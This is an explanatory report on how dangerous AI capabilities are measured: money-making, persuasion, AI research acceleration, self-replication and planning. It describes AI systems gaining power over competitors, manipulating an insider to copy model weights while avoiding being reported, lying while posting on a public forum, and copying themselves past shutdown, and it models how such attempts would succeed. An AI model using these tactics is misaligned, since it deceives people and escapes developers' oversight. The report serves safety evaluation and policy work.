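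An AI may be able to gain power over the people in a market without dominating it. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." Human companies do this all the time, often legally.

The strongest reason to measure economic skill is that money can buy what an AI lacks. Andon Labs' vending agents already pay people to restock their machines. Computing power is for sale too. If GPT-6 Sol's profit from one simulated year were real, it would pay for about 80 runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy. A few thousand dollars would not buy a data centre, but an AI could reinvest its profits. None of this would count toward a threshold based on damage.

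A more useful threshold would be whether an AI acting alone can earn more than it costs to run, including the hardware, for long enough to pay for more copies of itself. A developer could test this with real businesses, a fixed budget and no human help beyond what the model pays for. The test would count both honest and dishonest income but record them separately, because banks and regulators are likely to stop only the dishonest part. Judging by Andon Labs' 15 businesses, current models would fail this test. They would have a better chance if they could start with stolen money, which is one reason to read this result alongside the hacking scores.

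## How is propaganda measured, and how good is AI at it?

An AI that can't pay people might still persuade them to help it. In text conversations with strangers, AI systems already change opinions more than professional canvassers and champion debaters do. Most of that change fades within months, though, and little evidence so far suggests that AI has changed what large populations believe.

"Persuasion" covers at least three tasks that need different tests. An AI might have to persuade whoever it is talking to. It might have to manipulate a chosen insider, such as an engineer who can copy a model's weights, into doing one specific thing and keeping quiet about it. Or it might try to persuade a mass audience, which is what people usually mean by propaganda. Most of that audience won't be paying attention. Nearly all the good experiments are about the first task, but people often cite them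 as evidence about the other two.

### The standard experiment

Participants rate how much they agree with a statement, for example about a government policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assign some of them to talk with a persuader and the rest to have a neutral conversation, which serves as the control. Then everyone rates the statement again:

persuasive effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group.

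Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference between them should come from the persuasion. Researchers usually adjust for each person's first rating, which makes the estimate more precise.

They report the effect in percentage points, which are easy to misread as the share of people who changed their minds. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved from 20 to 30 out of 100 without anyone coming to agree, or that one person in ten swung from complete opposition to complete support.

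A large shift in opinion may not matter much if it is gone by the next week, so some researchers ask the same people again later and calculate how much of the effect remains. Others measure behaviour, such as whether people give money. The cost per person persuaded is the hardest to measure, and it depends on both the price of reaching people and how persuasive the messages are. Karnofsky's persuasion tripwire uses a similar measure, effect per dollar.

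Early trials found no clear advantage for AI over humans in persuasion. Linch (2026) reviews several of them in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. This was far better than the results of earlier attempts, but the trial did not compare GPT-4 with human persuaders. An Anthropic study from the same year found Claude 3 roughly as persuasive as people. In 2025, a meta-analysis of seven studies by Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and humans.

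Later trials favoured AI, though not all of them were fair comparisons. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four chatbots with a human advocate on immigration, and every chatbot shifted opinion more. But the human appeared in a video of 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote 614 words in a conversation and could respond to the participant. The chatbots may have won because of this difference in format, so a fair test has to give humans the same chance to talk.

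### AI against canvassers and debate champions

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four studies at Oxford and AISI in which AI and expert humans tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. The participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

In the first study, each conversation was about one of ten British policy questions and typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers told the AI models to persuade by providing information, which had worked best in earlier research. The weakest human group was a representative sample of online workers. A stronger group consisted of roughly the top tenth of the 1,154 online workers who competed in a three-week persuasion tournament. The strongest consisted of 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals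 of a major international competition.

The AI beat the debaters even though they had good reason to try hard. They chose the ten policy positions themselves, spent about eight hours of paid time researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000 plus a bonus for each conversation.

For the third study, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at £140 an hour. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers did no better than the winners of the amateur tournament.

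| Human persuaders | Number | Opinion shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row comes from the second study and compares the debaters only with the AI in that study. Before coaching, they were 6.0 points behind that AI.

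Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. No individual human beat the AI's average. The most persuasive was a coached debater with an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average.

The models in these studies included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The researchers also only prompted the models, without training them further. In an earlier and larger set of experiments, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues attributed much of a model's persuasive power to prompting and to extra training after the main run. A current model trained specifically to persuade might therefore do better than any AI in the table. AISI does not let its researchers share most of the transcripts, partly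 because they could be used to train such a model.

### Why the AI won

In the second study, the researchers first tried to close the gap by coaching 43 of the debaters with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. After eight hours of coaching, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation but were not significantly more persuasive.

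Without restrictions, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI roughly match the debaters' message length and response time, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

This suggests that the AI won mainly by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims in a normal conversation and about 12 when handicapped. Participants also rated the handicapped AI much lower on argument strength and how much they had learned, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This correlation between group averages doesn't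 show why claims work. Each claim might add a little, or making more claims might raise the chance of including the one argument a particular reader cares about.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were hardly any more likely to feel that a persuader had lied when more of its claims were false. This suggests that audiences may not recognize false propaganda.

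The AI's advantage seems to come from typing very fast and knowing a great deal, and nothing in the result suggests that it has discovered an argument nobody can resist. Human campaigners could copy some of this by pasting in prepared answers, which the experiment didn't allow. The advantage should also be smaller where people won't read 294 words at a time, as with most political advertising.

### Small change

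People can change their answer on a survey without giving anything up, so the fourth study tested whether they could be persuaded to give away money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children. The persuader was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

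Compared with a control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking with the AI and about 7 pence more after talking with a canvasser, making the AI more than three times as effective. Most of its lead came from larger donations, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

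This is real behaviour, but the stakes were tiny. Participants were deciding what to do with a coin they had just received, whereas donors to the firm's earlier campaigns gave away money they already had, a total of £824,297 from 22,583 people, or about £36 each. It is hard to say whether an AI that wins an extra 14 pence this way could also win an extra £14, let alone persuade someone to break the law.

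The effect on donations didn't last. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable influence on what the participants did with it.

Changes in opinion lasted slightly better. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three studies rated their policy questions again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A shift of nearly 2 points is fairly impressive for a single chat months earlier, but about 85% of the AI's original effect was gone.

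### Manipulating one insider

The average shift in opinion is a poor measure of whether an AI could manipulate an insider. To get its weights copied, for example, an AI would need to persuade one engineer to break a rule, without being reported by the engineers it failed to persuade. Making a hundred engineers slightly more sympathetic would not help.

Suppose that each engineer has a 1% chance of giving in and a 10% chance of reporting the attempt, and otherwise ignores it. If the AI keeps approaching new engineers until one of these things happens, its chance of succeeding first is

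1% / (1% + 10%) ≈ 9%.

If the AI became twice as persuasive, its chance would rise to about 17%. If it instead became so discreet that only 1% of engineers reported it, its chance would be 50%. So an AI with ordinary persuasive ability could be dangerous if it were good at choosing whom to approach and at dropping the subject before anyone became alarmed. None of the experiments above measured these skills, because participants had no reason to report the AI and nobody to report it to.

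Google DeepMind has tested manipulation separately from persuasion in general. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) defines manipulation as exploiting people's emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices. In nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, the researchers told models to manipulate participants, for example into making particular choices in a simulated investment task or preferring certain dietary supplements. They measured both how often the manipulation worked and how often the models tried manipulative tactics. The models used these tactics most when explicitly told to.

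The models were least effective on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another, so any single persuasion score is unreliable. A model that easily changes opinions on housing policy might completely fail to persuade a security engineer, or might do better than expected.

An insider who works with an AI every day may also come to trust it, whereas the survey participants talked to a stranger for a quarter of an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues say AI might not beat a persuader the audience knows, because messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship. Inside an AI company, the familiar persuader could be the AI. However, a company can train staff with access to model weights to expect manipulation, and it can require two people to approve anything important.

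A company could test this the way many already test their staff with fake phishing emails. Employees would agree in advance that an AI might at some point try to talk them into breaking a rule that is harmless to break. The company would then record how many broke the rule and how many reported the attempt.

### The cost of an audience

The main obstacle to persuading a mass audience is getting people to listen. Suppose a campaign sends AI-written messages to 100,000 people at $0.10 each, and 3% of them change their minds. The campaign has paid $10,000 to persuade 3,000 people, or the equivalent of 1,200 if only 40% of the effect lasts. If it also has to pay $5 to recruit each listener, for instance through advertising, the total rises to $510,000.

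| What the calculation includes | Total cost | People persuaded | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | $10,000 | 3,000 | $3.33 |
| Messages, with 40% of the effect lasting | $10,000 | 1,200 | $8.33 |
| Messages and recruitment, with 40% lasting | $510,000 | 1,200 | $425 |

In general,

cost per person = (cost of reaching a listener + cost of the message) / (share persuaded × share of the effect that lasts).

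Access to an audience can matter more than any amount of persuasive skill. A model that was twice as persuasive would reduce the last figure from $425 to about $213, and one that wrote its messages for free would reduce it only to about $417. Even a model that persuaded every listener would cost $12.75 per person persuaded, which is more than the $8.33 that the mediocre model costs when its audience is free.

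The numbers are invented, but recruiting people does cost money. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants about £12 an hour, or roughly £2.80 for each 14-minute conversation. The assumption that 40% of the effect lasts may be too high. If only 14% lasted, as in their follow-up on opinions, the $425 would rise to more than $1,200.

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week without being paid to, sometimes about politics. The company behind a popular chatbot could influence them by deciding which positions its models will argue for. An AI trying to spread propaganda would also reach far more people through such a chatbot than through a new website with no visitors, as long as the chatbot's developer didn't notice. Many users come back, so each conversation might renew an effect that had faded since the last one. Researchers have not yet tested whether the effects of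 repeated conversations add up.

To reach people outside chatbot apps, an AI has to get past the checks that social networks and messaging services use to keep out fake accounts. Labelling its messages as AI-written probably wouldn't do much to counter them, since experiments have not found that labels make such messages less persuasive.

### Forethought's lower estimate

Linch knows the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and thinks they are sound, but still rates AI below the professionals it beat. The assessment, from October 2026, uses four rough tiers:

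1. The median human.
2. The median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making sales.
3. The best humans, such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion.
4. Persuasion that is clearly superhuman in several important respects.

Linch's best guess is that current AI is between the first and second tiers. One reason is that the assessment covers far more than winning an argument, including building relationships, capturing attention, inventing ideologies and making some subjects unpleasant to think about. The other is that if AI were at least as good as professional persuaders, its effects in the world should be easier to see. Linch gives this general impression more weight than the experiments, with "moderate uncertainty."

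Some evidence suggests that experiments underestimate how persuasive AI is. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments written for a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich then had GPT-4o post on the forum itself, without telling its users, and it reached the 98th percentile at changing minds. It also lied freely, at one point posing as a rape victim. The study was unethical, but Linch argues that this makes it more realistic, because an AI trying to take power would not follow research ethics either. The two percentiles measure different things, so the gap between them is only suggestive.

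The lack of visible effects is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed public opinion. It is weaker evidence about AI's skill at persuasion, because even a very persuasive AI would have no visible effect without an audience, and a successful influence campaign might be hard to notice. The follow-up results, which came out after Linch's assessment, help explain why so little is visible. If most of the effect of a persuasive conversation disappears within a year, and few people have such conversations, we shouldn't expect to see much change in national opinion polls.

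The two ratings are therefore compatible. AI is better than professionals at changing a stranger's stated opinion through text, but there is no comparable evidence for most of the other abilities on Linch's list. Linch's tiers would be more useful for setting a threshold if they separated how persuasive a model is from how many people it reaches, since a model could suddenly gain a large audience without becoming more persuasive.

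### OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google added it

AI companies disagree about whether to treat persuasion as a severe risk. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked it as one of four categories and defined the Critical level as content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their own interests. The results of today's experiments fall well short of that level. The AI won over about half of the people who disagreed with it, and the only action it got people to take was giving a few pence.

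OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025 and gave two reasons. The first is that many of the problems need solutions from across society, such as ways to trace where online content came from. The second is that the framework covers only harms that cause enough deaths, injuries or economic damage, and OpenAI thinks persuasion risks don't qualify. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would deal with these risks through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

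The decision had critics. Fortune quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators rather than a core risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but thought this did not "get OpenAI off the hook."

OpenAI's second reason is consistent with its definition, because a manipulated election might kill nobody and have no obvious financial cost. But a standard based on damage can miss a step towards a takeover, as it can with stolen money. The framework does mention "successful social engineering attacks" under long-range autonomy, one of its research categories. Such attacks are close to the insider case, which is arguably the one that matters most to an AI developer.

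Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places a model at this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and has not specified how large a change, or how many people affected, would count as substantial. It recommends only moderate security for such a model because the harm would come relatively slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI had also cited society's defences as a reason to remove the category.

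The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation alongside hacking, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI therefore covers manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, which defines it as "the strategic distortion of human behavior," including election interference. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks but is in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation.

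Neither company has settled its rules. Google DeepMind's current version dates from April 2026. OpenAI was still using its April 2025 framework when it rated Astra Critical for hacking on 1 September 2026, two weeks after announcing a rewrite. Constantin reports that OpenAI thinks the old framework no longer fits the systems it is building. A new version could cover persuasion again, but OpenAI has not promised that.

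OpenAI currently holds that watching for manipulation after release may work better than testing for it beforehand. This is sensible for influence campaigns, because a test can't predict how many people a campaign will reach, and a company can look for hundreds of accounts pushing the same story. But a developer can't watch an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computers. An AI could also try to manipulate the developer's own staff before release, when monitoring public users wouldn't help.

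## How are AI research and long independent work measured?

An AI that is bad at making money or persuading people may not stay that way. If it could do AI research, it could help build a successor with the missing skill. If it could copy itself and keep running without human help, it would have more time to find another way. People worry about these abilities because of what they might lead to, so tests of them need to measure progress towards independence from humans.

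### Cotra's three milestones

Karnofsky's AI research tripwire covers both AI that does the work of a top company's research teams and AI that dramatically speeds up progress. These can come years apart. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes them by imagining that all the humans working in an industry suddenly stop, and then that all the machines do. Farm machines have multiplied what each worker can produce, but without people the combine harvesters would sit idle and output would fall to zero.

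For a field that uses both humans and AIs, the two losses are

loss without humans = 1 − (output of AIs alone / output of both)

loss without AIs = 1 − (output of humans alone / output of both).

Cotra then defines three milestones:

- **Adequacy** is the first time that the loss without humans is less than 100%. The AIs can make some progress alone, however slowly.
- **Parity** is the first time that removing the AIs would cost more than removing the humans.
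- **Supremacy** is the first time that output would rise if the humans left.

The table works through an invented company, with its total research output set to 100 at every stage.

| Stage | AIs alone | Humans alone | Loss without humans | Loss without AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 50 | 100% | 50% |
| Adequacy | 5 | 40 | 95% | 60% |
| Parity | 50 | 45 | 50% | 55% |
| Cotra's "full automation" | 80 | 15 | 20% | 85% |
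| Supremacy | 105 | 5 | −5% | 95% |

In the first row, AI has doubled the company's output, but research would still stop without people. The two losses don't have to add up to 100%, because humans and AIs make each other more productive. The numbers for humans alone shrink because the staff account for less of a growing total, not because they are getting worse.

Chess programs reached supremacy long ago. A human who teams up with one can at best avoid making its moves worse, and still has living expenses to cover.

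Cotra thinks AI is very close to adequacy at AI research and expects it to get there within a couple of years. If AI agents had to do all of the research today, she thinks they would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that they were already adequate, since tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might advance the field a little over several years. No company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it, so this first milestone would probably pass unnoticed, which makes it a poor warning sign.

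She expects parity in AI research perhaps two years after adequacy, when the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. Supremacy might follow within another year.

The same milestones apply to AI production, which includes chip factories, their equipment suppliers, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. AI research might pass parity before AI production reaches adequacy, for example if AIs could design a better chip without help but no factory could make it without human technicians. An AI that took power then would still need people to keep its hardware working, and would have to pay, trick or force them to do it.

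Cotra expects the gap to close once automated research produces AIs that learn physical skills from far less data. The main work left would be installing AI in enough places and building enough robots. This seems like the least certain part of the forecast, since American factories took decades to benefit from electricity even though they already knew how to use it.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers it plausible that within 5 to 10 years an AI population could survive and grow without humans. In her conversation with Lee, she calls this more likely than not within 10 years. She also suggests weaker versions of this milestone that might be more useful to policymakers, such as how many people an AI population would need, and whether they would have to be experts or could simply follow the AI's instructions. She thinks that by the time AI production reached supremacy, taking over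 the world would be trivial for AI systems that wanted to. A threshold set there would come far too late, so most of the testing is about research.

### Tests of research skill

No company will send all its researchers home to see what happens. Testers instead give models pieces of research work.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tried to determine whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had 10 business days of access and used five tasks for its capability tests. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested how well the model could judge conceptual arguments.

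The speedrun is easy to score because testers only need to check whether a program trains the model to the required standard faster. METR's later tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 relied heavily on the speedrun. METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on "verifiable tasks," where testers can readily check success. METR was uncertain, but thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

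That judgement also drew on a questionnaire Anthropic filled in and an interview with one of its researchers. METR did the work unpaid and approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit the draft. This is better than a company assessing itself, though it isn't the same as an outsider testing a finished product without the company's help.

Models do much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its staff scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

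One explanation for the gap is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is much easier when a computer can check the answer. A computer can immediately test a model's solutions to millions of coding problems, but nobody can judge that quickly whether a million research directions were worth pursuing. However, a rating of "not useful" doesn't show how close a model came to being useful. If the staff's standard was high, models could improve a lot before passing any of the evaluations, and then might pass several at once.

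High benchmark scores don't guarantee good work either. Hong tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were among the models that fell short of the standard for employees. Epoch studies AI rather than building it, so this is only indirect evidence about research inside an AI company.

Poor judgement may be the weakness that most keeps models from doing research without people. A company can compensate for a model's mediocre ideas by generating a thousand of them, but someone then has to pick the good ones. If the models can't, running more of them mostly produces more ideas to sort. However, a company training a model can test many ideas by running experiments.

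### How long a job can models finish?

The best-known measure of independent work is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the time horizon of public models, using more tasks than the original March 2025 version. Newsroom America reports that the horizon doubled every four months on the original plot.

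A horizon of 16 hours refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours, though the model may finish them in minutes. A model with this horizon wouldn't necessarily be able to replace an employee for two days, because the test tasks come with instructions and a way to score the result. An employee knows the company, asks colleagues what a vague request means, and notices when a task is no longer worth doing.

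The horizon is also getting harder to measure, because the best models can now do most of the tasks. When a model fails only a handful, its 50% point depends largely on those few failures and the shape of the fitted curve. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had reduced its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

A 20% error sounds serious, but it is small compared with the trend. If horizons double every four months, the number of months it takes to make up a 20% reduction is

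4 × log₂(1 / 0.8) ≈ 1.3.

The correction therefore changes the date at which a model reaches a given horizon by less than six weeks. The trend could hold despite many errors of this size, but the difference between, say, 16 hours and 19 is too small to base a threshold on.

METR's latest update, from November 2026, responds to the shortage of hard tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." According to Newsroom America, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take humans far longer than the old ones. METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

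The lengths of longer tasks have to be estimated, because it is expensive to pay skilled people to spend weeks on a task just to time them. If testers estimate that a task takes 200 hours and it really takes 100, a model that completes it is credited with a task twice as long as the one it did. The same error across all the longest tasks would be equivalent to four months of progress on the old trend.

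The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor called METR's move towards more creative evaluations a welcome change, and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. There may not be a single time horizon to measure. A model could handle a month of programming but less than a day of deciding what to program, and a long independent project requires both.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

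Companies often describe the effect of AI on their research by how much code it writes. In text that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, the Anthropic Institute reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This shows that their work has changed, but research is probably not going eight times as fast. AI makes code easier to produce, so engineers may now write programs that they would have skipped before.

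Experiments can measure how much time an AI model saves people. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave participants eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes, or further trains, an AI model. They randomly assigned each participant to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

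The experiment compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. If Opus 4.6 already helped, the total benefit of Fable 5 is greater than 1.8. But this was a pilot with a single task, where timing gives immediate feedback.

Speeding up one kind of work also has a limited effect on the whole. If a kind of work takes up a share f of researchers' time and AI makes it s times as fast, then

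overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f / s].

If half of all research work is like METR's task, making that half 1.8 times as fast makes research as a whole only about 1.3 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, research would be only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. For research to go much faster than that, AI has to help with nearly everything, including the judgement tasks it does badly.

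The most direct evidence on a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

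These figures give a rough idea of how much speed Anthropic would lose without AIs. If the old rate of progress is 1, the new rate is 2, and AI accounts for between half and all of the difference, Anthropic would progress at a rate between 1 and 1.5 without that extra help. It would lose between 25% and 50% of its current speed, and perhaps more, since AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025. But the loss without humans could still be 100%, because research could double in speed even if AIs can do nothing alone, as in the first row of the table above.

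Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the estimate. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it.

The estimate has immediate consequences for Anthropic's own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that it has two conditions:

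1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
2. AI doing AI research plausibly explains this, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic wrote in a filing to potential investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The estimate is 2, but the range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show which of them is right. This uncertainty is a reason to take the precautions now, because narrowing the range could take months, during which research may be moving at double speed.

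OpenAI's speed-based Critical threshold for self-improvement is five times the pace of 2024, much higher than Anthropic's. A company could therefore be well past Anthropic's threshold and still be less than halfway to OpenAI's.

Mowshowitz and Cotra both think that a simple extrapolation leads to something extreme within about a year. Mowshowitz writes of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems that then make further improvements, and Cotra of superintelligence. A toy calculation shows how so short a period is possible. If research speed takes 12 months to double, then 6 months to double again, then 3, and so on, the total time for all the doublings is

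12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months.

All the doublings after the first happen in the second year. This pattern can't hold forever, because no company can run infinitely many experiments, so it matters how far it would continue before something slowed it down. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But poor judgement could become a bottleneck, because each speed-up in programming makes the unautomated work a larger share of what remains.

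### Google's two accounts

Google's experience seems to differ from Anthropic's. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no "significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research at Google. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved.

It is hard to measure how much humans still contribute. A company could count the code changes that a person worked on, but a change that someone designed and half wrote would count the same as one where they typed a single sentence of guidance. If the guidance kept getting shorter, the human contribution could shrink greatly without changing the count. A better measure would record how long people spent on each change and how much worse the result would have been without them.

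On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, and also links it to the faster release schedule.

The situation may have changed in a few weeks, or both accounts could be true at once. The News International describes the approach as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors. AI can help with all of that without significantly speeding up the whole process, particularly if people spend the time they save on something else. The October report is the better evidence for estimating acceleration, because a safety report has to define what it measures and an executive in an interview doesn't.

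Computing power, staff and AI assistance have all increased together at Google and Anthropic, and neither company has a control group that would isolate the effect of AI assistance. METR's estimate that AI is responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration and Google's finding of no significant acceleration are therefore both partly judgement calls. They may differ partly because the companies do research differently and partly because the assessments define acceleration differently.

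### Routine development or self-improvement?

If recursive self-improvement meant any use of AI to build AI, every leading company would already be doing it and the term would be useless as a warning. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a disagreement, at a workshop on automating AI research, over what AI's growing role means. Some observers see it as evidence that full automation is coming, possibly followed by rapid gains that people would struggle to understand or control. Others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

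The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is trying to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* covers this question and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the same model could be an ordinary coding assistant at one company and the manager of an unattended research programme at another, and a test of the model alone would not show the difference.

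The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) announced the project in August, with an $875,000 grant and the Future of Life Institute as a partner. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like."

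Two facts would go a long way towards distinguishing routine development from self-improvement: whether a person still chooses what to try and decides whether the result is good enough to keep, and whether each improved model makes the next improvement come sooner. A company that uses AI to fix bugs in its training code, with people choosing the experiments, would be doing routine development even if AI wrote every line. If models chose the experiments, trained their replacements and handed over to them, and each round was faster than the last, that would clearly be self-improvement. Most companies are probably somewhere in between. Unlike "true" self-improvement, both facts can be observed by people inside a company.

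### Copying itself

An AI could also become independent of its developer by getting a copy of itself running somewhere the developer doesn't control. RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in 2025, breaks this into four parts: getting resources such as money and computers, getting its own weights, getting a copy running on new computers, and keeping it running for a long time.

The best model AISI tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was given ten attempts at each task and scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. AISI concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they could already do many of the steps involved. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some services require and to set up copies that would reliably stay running.

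Allowing ten attempts raises the scores, since a model with a 7% chance on each independent attempt has a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once. One missing part can be enough to stop a model from copying itself, so passing 15 of the 20 groups doesn't mean it is three quarters of the way there.

These results are also old. Models have since become much better at hacking, which should make some parts of the task easier. The businesses they run still tend to lose money, and a copy that can't pay for its computers will not last long unless it steals them. Only a new test of the complete task would show how much these changes matter together.

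Even a complete test would leave out how quickly people respond. The average number of new copies that each copy makes before someone shuts it down is

R = attempts per week × chance that an attempt succeeds × weeks before shutdown.

Suppose each copy tries to copy itself twice a week, a fifth of the attempts succeed, and a copy survives for three weeks. Each copy then makes an average of 1.2 new copies (R = 1.2), and the population grows. If defenders cut survival to two weeks, R falls to 0.8 and the population eventually dies out, even though the model is just as skilled. A laboratory can measure the success rate, but it can only guess how long a copy would survive, because no responsible tester will release a self-copying AI onto the internet to find out.

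### Planning and political strategy

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed long-horizon planning and political strategy among dangerous capabilities. There are still few good tests of either. METR's time horizons and Andon Labs' vending machine tests measure part of planning, since a model has to keep track of a long job. But neither involves a goal that takes years to reach or opponents trying to work out what the model is trying to do.

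Long plans are difficult partly because small errors add up. If every step of a 100-step plan must succeed and each has a 99% chance, the whole plan succeeds with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

If the model can notice and repair nine out of ten of its mistakes, the chance of failure at each step drops to 0.1%, and the plan succeeds about 90% of the time. Recovering from errors can therefore matter more than being a little better at each step. A good test would disrupt the plan halfway through, for example by having a supplier vanish or an ally change sides, and record whether the model adapted.

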